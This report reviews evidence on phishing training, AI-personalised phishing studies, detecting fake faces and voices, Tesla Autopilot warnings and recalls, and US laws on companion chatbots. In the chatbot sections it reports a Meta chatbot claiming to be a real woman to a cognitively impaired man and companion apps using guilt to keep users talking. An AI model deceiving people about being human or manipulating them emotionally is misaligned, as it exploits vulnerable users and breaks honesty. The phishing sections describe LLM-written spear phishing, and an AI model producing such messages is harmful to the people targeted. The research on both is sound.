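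Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, or to install harmful software. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. They first presented the results in May 2025, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

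The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups, and everyone received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups got lessons, either as a page to read or as an interactive exercise. The lessons were either general or about the email the person had just clicked on. The fifth group saw only an error page.

Across the trial's ten emails, the untrained group clicked an average of about 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied much more by email: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

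The effect was small partly because the lesson reached only people who clicked, typically about a tenth of the staff in any month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. The trial is therefore good evidence of what an employer gets from such a programme, but not of what an attentive reader would learn.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were offered one and didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with. But finishing a read-only lesson brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped.

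All employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, probably because the course never worked. The result would look the same if the course's effect never faded, but that is unlikely because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that gains on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months.

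In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this type of lesson could make people more likely to fall for phishing. In a later, smaller study by Lain's group, which Ho and colleagues describe, lessons helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for clicking again, so the benefit may come mostly from being reminded about phishing.

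Some older experiments found larger effects. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists one where unsafe reactions fell by 43% between the first week and the second. That experiment had no untrained group, so the fall may only mean that the second week's emails were less tempting. A 2017 experiment in the same list did have an untrained group. It found that mindfulness training, which teaches people to stop and think about a request, worked better than more training in rules for spotting phishing when people were tested ten days later.

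### When AI writes the message

The San Diego trial compared lessons and was not designed to test AI-written emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to staff at a German university for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the first five results in a profile and used it to write a personalised email, such as an invitation to a relevant conference. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about three US cents to produce.

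| Type of email | People targeted | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

In Czybik and colleagues' study, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two among people with information about them online. This estimate compares the personalised emails, which went only to such people, with generic emails sent to 600 of them chosen at random, roughly 5% to 7% of whom clicked. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison is not quite fair because most of the generic emails went to people with no information about them online.

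A tenth of people clicked even though the university had sent everyone a warning and training materials a week before the first emails. Because everyone received them, the study can't measure the effect of training. The click rate might be higher with a better model, because the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a study of 101 people, fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

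AI also removes some of the signs that phishing lessons have traditionally taught people to look for, such as bad grammar and a greeting to "dear customer". In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails less suspicious than samples of real phishing, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports that personal details made people more willing to click, and made those who wouldn't click less inclined to report the message. But people often remained suspicious of requests, such as to confirm a password, even when the message looked professional. Because scammers still have to ask for something, a lesson about requests should stay useful for longer than one about spelling.

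### Faces, voices and video

The same problem affects lessons on fake pictures. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute lesson on typical flaws in AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then practised on ten faces and were told after each one whether they were right. They included ordinary people and "super-recognisers", the 1% to 2% of people with an exceptional memory for faces. In one test, participants judged whether single faces were real or fake. In the other, they picked the fake from a pair of faces, one real and one fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

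| Participants | Single fakes spotted, no lesson | Single fakes spotted, after lesson | Fake picked from pair, no lesson | Fake picked from pair, after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 51% | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 54% | 64% |

The rise from 31% to 51% could simply mean that people called more faces fake, so the researchers also counted how often they called real faces fake. On the two counts together, ordinary people did worse than chance without the lesson, because they found the fakes more convincing than the real faces. After the lesson they no longer had this bias, but they called real faces fake about as often as fake ones, which is no better than chance. Only the trained super-recognisers could reliably tell the two apart. A bank could perhaps employ some of them to check identity photographs, but most targets of romance scams won't be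 super-recognisers.

The trained and untrained participants were different people, and the researchers tested the trained ones straight after the lesson. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* leaves the question of whether the effect lasts to future research.

The same lesson probably wouldn't work on the image generators of 2026. All the fakes came from StyleGAN3, released in 2021, and the lesson taught flaws that this type of generator tends to leave. Newer generators work differently and make different mistakes, and their developers have a strong incentive to remove visible flaws. A viewer who has learned to look for a middle tooth may even take its absence as a sign that the face is real. In a separate University of New South Wales study, ordinary people without such a lesson judged 50.7% of faces correctly, according to BBC Science Focus'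 *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*.

Older studies of fake voices and videos are no more encouraging. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London, 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech. They spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Nils Köbis and colleagues found in 2021 that neither raising people's awareness of deepfake videos nor paying them for accuracy made them better at detecting the fakes. Today's generators are far better than those in either study, so people would probably spot less than 73% of fake speech now.

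### Warning people about manipulation in advance

Some psychologists teach people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them, an approach called inoculation or prebunking. The techniques stay much the same whether a person or a machine writes the message, so this knowledge should date more slowly. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a trial of short videos, shown as YouTube adverts, about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, viewers answered one question about the technique in an invented headline, and were about five percentage points more likely to get it right than people who hadn't seen a video.

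Rakoen Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 11,000 people, published in 2025, to study how long such effects last. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games tended to fade sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effects last longer.

The YouTube question could not show whether viewers also came to distrust honest headlines. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on prebunking games in 2023 to check for this effect. They found that players rated more news as false, including true news, and had not become better at telling true news from false. Videos may do better than games, but if a test contains only manipulative material, training that just makes people more distrustful will look like a success.

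### An AI fact-checker and its users

People can also ask an AI system whether a story is true. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that people who did this for a month became worse at detecting misinformation on their own, but the paper it is based on supports a weaker claim.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people judge news pictures with headlines, half of them AI-made fakes, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items without the chatbot.

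Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average when people had the chatbot's help. This is partly because the researchers had already removed the six items the chatbot got wrong, which nobody can do with real news. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

MIT News compares the week 4 result with people's ability "before the study started", but the paper's baseline is their performance straight after using the chatbot in week 0. The better measure of lasting skill is their accuracy in the first part of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day. It fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be chance.

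The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, and participants may have been tired or bored by the end of their third 40-minute session. So the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot taught people nothing lasting, but only weak evidence that it harmed them. About a quarter of participants grew more confident that the AI was teaching them, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to whether it was.

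Rani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should ask questions instead of giving answers. People whose chatbot had asked guiding questions were somewhat better at judging fakes afterwards. But the researchers looked for such links across many conversational habits and assigned none of them at random, so the suggestion still needs testing.

### When fakes are rare

Most of these experiments showed people roughly as many fakes as genuine items. Fakes are usually much rarer in daily life, so general suspicion does more damage there, as it does with chatbots that seldom make mistakes. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people accepted 25.3% of phishing emails as genuine and flagged 11.2% of genuine emails as phishing. Suppose an employee with these error rates gets 1,000 emails, 10 of them phishing, and a lesson makes her more suspicious. If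 it cuts the share of phishing she misses by 10 percentage points and raises the share of genuine emails she flags by 5, she would catch about one more phishing email and wrongly flag about 50 more genuine ones.

| | Phishing missed | Genuine emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 25.3% of 10 ≈ 2.5 | 11.2% of 990 ≈ 111 |
| After the lesson | 15.3% of 10 ≈ 1.5 | 16.2% of 990 ≈ 160 |

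For each extra phishing email that people catch after the lesson, they raise about 50 more false alarms, so the lesson is worthwhile only if a missed phishing email does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one email in 1,000 is phishing, this ratio rises to about 500. A typical experiment uses equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, which lowers the ratio to 0.5 and makes the lesson look much more worthwhile.

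The lesson may still be worthwhile at work. If a false alarm takes a minute to check and a stolen password takes the company several days to deal with, preventing one theft is worth 50 false alarms. Lain and colleagues found that a large company could handle its employees' reports of suspicious emails without much trouble. False alarms do more harm when people have no easy way to check. Someone who has learned to distrust every urgent call may hang up on her bank when it rings about a real theft, and a voter who dismisses a genuine recording of a politician may never find out that it was real.

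### Defences that don't depend on spotting the fake

Nobody knows precisely how much fraud now involves AI, because victims rarely know who or what wrote a message. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that attributed 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails to AI, but models have improved so much since then that the figure is of little use for estimating the share in 2026. The money and time an attacker spends are more informative. Each email from the German researchers' software cost three cents and the click rate was 10%, so each click cost about 30 cents. The researcher who wrote emails by hand spent seven minutes on each, or about half an hour of skilled work per click.

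Training can do little against emails this cheap. If 50 employees each get one and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is more than 99%. A course that halved the click rate, a far better result than any in the San Diego trial, would still leave a 92% chance. Filters don't solve the problem either, since the German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider technical limits on the damage from a click the most reliable protection, though they also recommend teaching people about personalised phishing.

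One such limit is phishing-resistant sign-in, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls the gold standard. When an employee registers with a website, her phone or security key creates a secret and stores it with the site's address. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the device uses the secret to sign it, but only if the browser is at the stored address. A fake page at another address gets no usable signature, even if the employee believes it is real. A code sent by text message offers less protection, because she can type it into the fake page and the thief can use it on the real one within seconds. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. This is the company's own claim and there was no control group, but the reported effect is far larger than any found for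 training.

A security key can't help when the victim makes the payment. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. He then joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and sent the thieves about $25 million. His suspicion was right, but he tested it by how the people on the call looked and sounded. A rule that large payments need a call back to a known number, or approval from a second person, would have given him a better test.

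Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives a victim time to calm down or talk to someone, but it also delays some honest payments. The law's effect on fraud will be hard to isolate, because in the same month Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of such scams.

Employees can still help by reporting suspicious emails. If each of the 50 recipients has a 10% chance of reporting the email, the chance that at least one does is also more than 99%, and the security team can then warn the others or block the sender. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, and that people kept reporting over many months. AI personalisation makes this harder because every recipient gets a different message. But the attackers in the German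 study reused a small set of sender names, which a filter could have blocked after the first few reports.

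## Warnings in driver-assistance systems and companion chatbots

A warning works only if the user notices it and acts on it, whereas a security key protects an employee even after a fake page has fooled her. Driver-assistance systems and companion chatbots have both relied heavily on warnings. Tesla's Autopilot reminds drivers to watch the road, and companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, remind users that they are talking to a machine. People have died while using Autopilot, and others have killed themselves after long, intimate conversations with a chatbot.

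### Crashes on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when it fails. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reports that the agency found many drivers had taken no action to avoid a crash even though the car had warned them.

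NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. The agency excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost traction on a slippery road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and not noticed. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467, which killed 14 people, were in the first group.

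For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to react. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough to travel more than 150 metres at 70 miles per hour. In 82% of the incidents with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention check, which mainly tested for a slight force on the steering wheel. A driver can supply that force with one hand while looking at a phone. NHTSA also found that Tesla was unusual among its competitors in combining weak checks with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, which gave drivers a reason not to steer. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then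 resumed.

Tesla's defence is that it told drivers what to do. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their attention on the road and hands on the wheel at all times, and it describes the problem as "driver misuse". An earlier NHTSA inquiry, which followed a fatal crash in Florida and closed in January 2017, gives this defence some support. According to Electrek, the agency concluded that Tesla had informed drivers of the system's limits, "although perhaps not as specific as it could be".

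Few of these drivers could therefore fairly say that nobody had warned them. But NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the later investigation, called the misuse foreseeable. If a company knows that many customers will ignore an instruction, repeating it is a weak safeguard, even if the customers share the blame.

### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The cars downloaded a software update that made the warnings larger on some models, and checked attention more strictly just after the driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights and junctions away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. A new setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting,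 accidentally overriding Autosteer would also turn off cruise control, and the car would slow down enough for the driver to notice.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, far better coverage than New York's hiring audits achieved.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the first investigation, the agency opened a second one into whether the remedy worked (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, explains the agency's doubts. When the camera that watches the driver was covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the new attention check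 after releasing it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

The letter also lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update, to spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
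| Autosteer switched off by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crash types hardly changed, so there is no sign that the update reduced one type more than another, though 20 crashes are too few to say much. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall began average between four and five a month. This apparent fall of three quarters is hard to interpret because the later count was preliminary, left out cars that hadn't yet received the update, and may have missed crashes not yet reported.

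A fairer comparison would use crashes per mile. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update, but the agency does not appear to have published a result in the more than two and a half years since it opened the inquiry.

### What drivers believed and how they behaved

The name "Autopilot" may have worked against Tesla's warnings. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using five driver-assistance systems, giving them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, no more than 33% did. Most respondents didn't own a Tesla, so the survey measures what the name suggests to people rather than what owners had learned from the car.

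In 2022 the same institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. The share who said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving was 42% for Autopilot, 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise and 12% for Nissan's system. Super Cruise has a much more modest name than Autopilot and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, so a misleading name is only part of the problem. Drivers also learn from how the system performs, and months of good driving may persuade them more than the manual does.

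Warnings do change some behaviour. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they spent more time looking away or doing other things between warnings.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not step in. In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor of Volvo and his colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its lane. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some apparently assumed that the car would avoid it. People may trust a car more on a test track than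 on a public road, but the result is a serious problem for any remedy that consists of better attention checks.

### Tesla's systems in 2026

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled consumers. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using the name in its California marketing and so kept its licence to sell cars in the state. Electrek (2026) adds that Tesla discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States in January. According to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026), the change affects only new cars in the United States and Canada, and existing owners keep the software. Most of the drivers the recall was meant to protect can therefore still use Autopilot.

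Attention has moved to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets but still needs a driver ready to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or dust. The software either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggested that these drivers may not have known they had to intervene.

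In this case, the car's own warning depended on the cameras that were failing, whereas in the Autopilot investigation, drivers ignored hazards they could have seen. The full self-driving investigation covers more than three million cars and could end in a forced recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

### What the chatbot laws require

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that keep up something like a personal relationship with users and exclude those that only answer customers' questions.

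| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling adults that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues | Only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human |
| Telling minors | The same as for adults | If the company knows the user is a minor: a disclosure, and a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Self-harm | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user to a crisis service |
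| Enforcement | The attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

The three-hour rule could miss some of the heaviest users. A teenager who has ten 40-minute conversations in a day spends six hours and 40 minutes with the chatbot, but if the company treats each as a new conversation, no reminder appears.

Unlike the reminders, California's self-harm protocols partly restrict what the chatbot may produce, and that part doesn't depend on the user's choices. The protocols also require referrals, which help only if the user acts on them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its defence, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the referrals appeared as intended but were not enough. OpenAI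 had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

### Whether the reminders help

No published trial seems to have tested the reminders these laws require, so the evidence comes from experiments on people's beliefs about who they are talking to. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people talked about their feelings with a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot. Those who believed this benefited about as much as the others. Believing that a partner is a machine evidently doesn't prevent an emotional response, so a reminder may not prevent attachment.

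Other experiments found that the label does matter. In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues reported that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. Such a disclosure might weaken an unhealthy attachment, or it might take comfort from someone who has little of it. The experiment involved brief exchanges with strangers, so it can't show which would happen after months with the same companion.

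Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that requiring reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot know what it is, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding is one of the ways attachment grows. Reminding an isolated person that her only confidant isn't human may deepen her loneliness. In the worst case, she may feel that she has to leave the human world to be with the chatbot.

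Their argument fits Laestadius's earlier study of 582 online posts by users of Replika, a companion app. Some of these users felt obliged to look after the chatbot even though they knew it was software. But forum posts can't show how common this is, and nobody has measured either the harm or the benefit of a reminder.

Supporters of the laws can reply that some users don't know they are talking to a machine. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old from New Jersey, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. Reuters, which reported the case, noted that the chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. A clearer reminder might have helped him, but the chatbot would still have been contradicting it. Forbidding the chatbot to claim to be human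 would have been a more direct remedy.

California's approach to adults partly meets both concerns because it requires the notice only where someone could be misled, while New York requires the same reminder for confused users and lonely ones. A break reminder may also help by interrupting a long session, whatever the user believes. The laws set only a minimum frequency, so a company could randomly assign adult users to hourly or three-hourly reminders, or to different wordings, and compare their distress and time spent a few months later.

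### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the characters. The app had displayed a message above every chat saying that everything the characters said was made up, and *The New York Times* reported that Sewell knew the character wasn't a real person. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too.

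Character.AI first added more warnings, including a notice after an hour of use. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others in January 2026. It announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism. In December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude minors' accounts and data.

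### Warning users or removing the option

Tesla could similarly have limited Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. According to Tesla's recall report, these are motorways and similar roads without cross traffic, unless Autosteer is running with the separate city-streets feature. Drivers could switch it on elsewhere, and still could after the recall, though with stricter checks. In July 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a turning lorry on a rural highway with cross traffic in Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, the driver would have been steering, and would at least have had a stronger reason to look ahead.

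The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on roads the company had mapped. But more than half of its users in the 2022 survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, so limiting where a system works doesn't eliminate over-reliance on the roads where people can use it.

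Limits have drawbacks that warnings avoid. Careful drivers lose a feature they used safely, and teenagers who found comfort in a chatbot lose that comfort or move to an app from a less scrupulous company. Character.AI also had to work out who was under 18, and any method of doing so will let some minors through and shut out some adults. Removing a feature can also distress users. When Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, many users described something like grief, and moderators of a user forum posted details of suicide-prevention services. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about reminders applies at least as strongly to taking the companion away, which is a reason to do it gradually.

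Whether to warn users or remove the option depends largely on whether the maker can recognise the dangerous situation in advance. A car can detect what kind of road it is on, and a company can decide that its chatbot will never encourage suicide. In those cases, a warning leaves users to do something the software could do more reliably, and few people lose anything of value if the maker removes the option. A car is much worse at detecting whether its driver has understood what is happening, and a chatbot company can't easily distinguish between lonely users who benefit from the chatbot and those who are withdrawing from their friends. A warning may be the best available measure in these cases, but the maker should test whether it works.

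Makers also have a commercial reason to prefer warnings. A warning, like the training records that employers may keep under the EU's AI Act, shifts some of the blame to the user. It also doesn't reduce use of the product much. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep them talking. This manipulation works against any reminder to take a break that the same app displays.

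### What the deaths can show about cause

NHTSA has good evidence from videos and data logs that many drivers didn't react to hazards they had time to see. This evidence doesn't show how many of those drivers would have been just as distracted without Autopilot, or how many crashes Autopilot prevented. A system may also have been on during a crash without causing it, and a driver's word may not be enough to establish that it was on. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas in June 2026, the driver told police he had been using the self-driving software. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

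In other cases the company may hold the missing evidence. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports.

Crash rates could show whether the warnings prevent crashes, but Tesla's data are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned the data behind Tesla's claims, including a claim of "85% less crashes" under a revised method.

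The kind of road can also mislead. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and that driver assistance makes no difference at all. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, but only 30% of their unassisted ones, the crash rates per million miles will be

assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

unassisted: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1

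The system would appear to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevented none. A company can correct for this by comparing crash rates on similar roads, but outsiders can't check the correction without the mileage data.

The chatbot evidence is weaker still. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and sometimes how the user replied. In the worst cases it is reasonable to think that the conversation contributed to the death, but the transcript can't show whether the person would have died anyway. No jury decided this in the Garcia case because it was settled. A list of deaths also can't establish that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, and some of them would die by suicide even if the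 chatbot had no effect or prevented other deaths.

Experiments have so far measured milder outcomes. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues found in short experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness. Both findings could be true if a conversation relieves loneliness briefly but heavy use replaces time with other people.

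Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report annually how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. If a company's total doubles, its users may be in greater distress, its software may have become better at detecting distress, or the company may have twice as many users. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of users and, for a sample of users who agreed to a follow-up, whether the referral led them to contact anyone.
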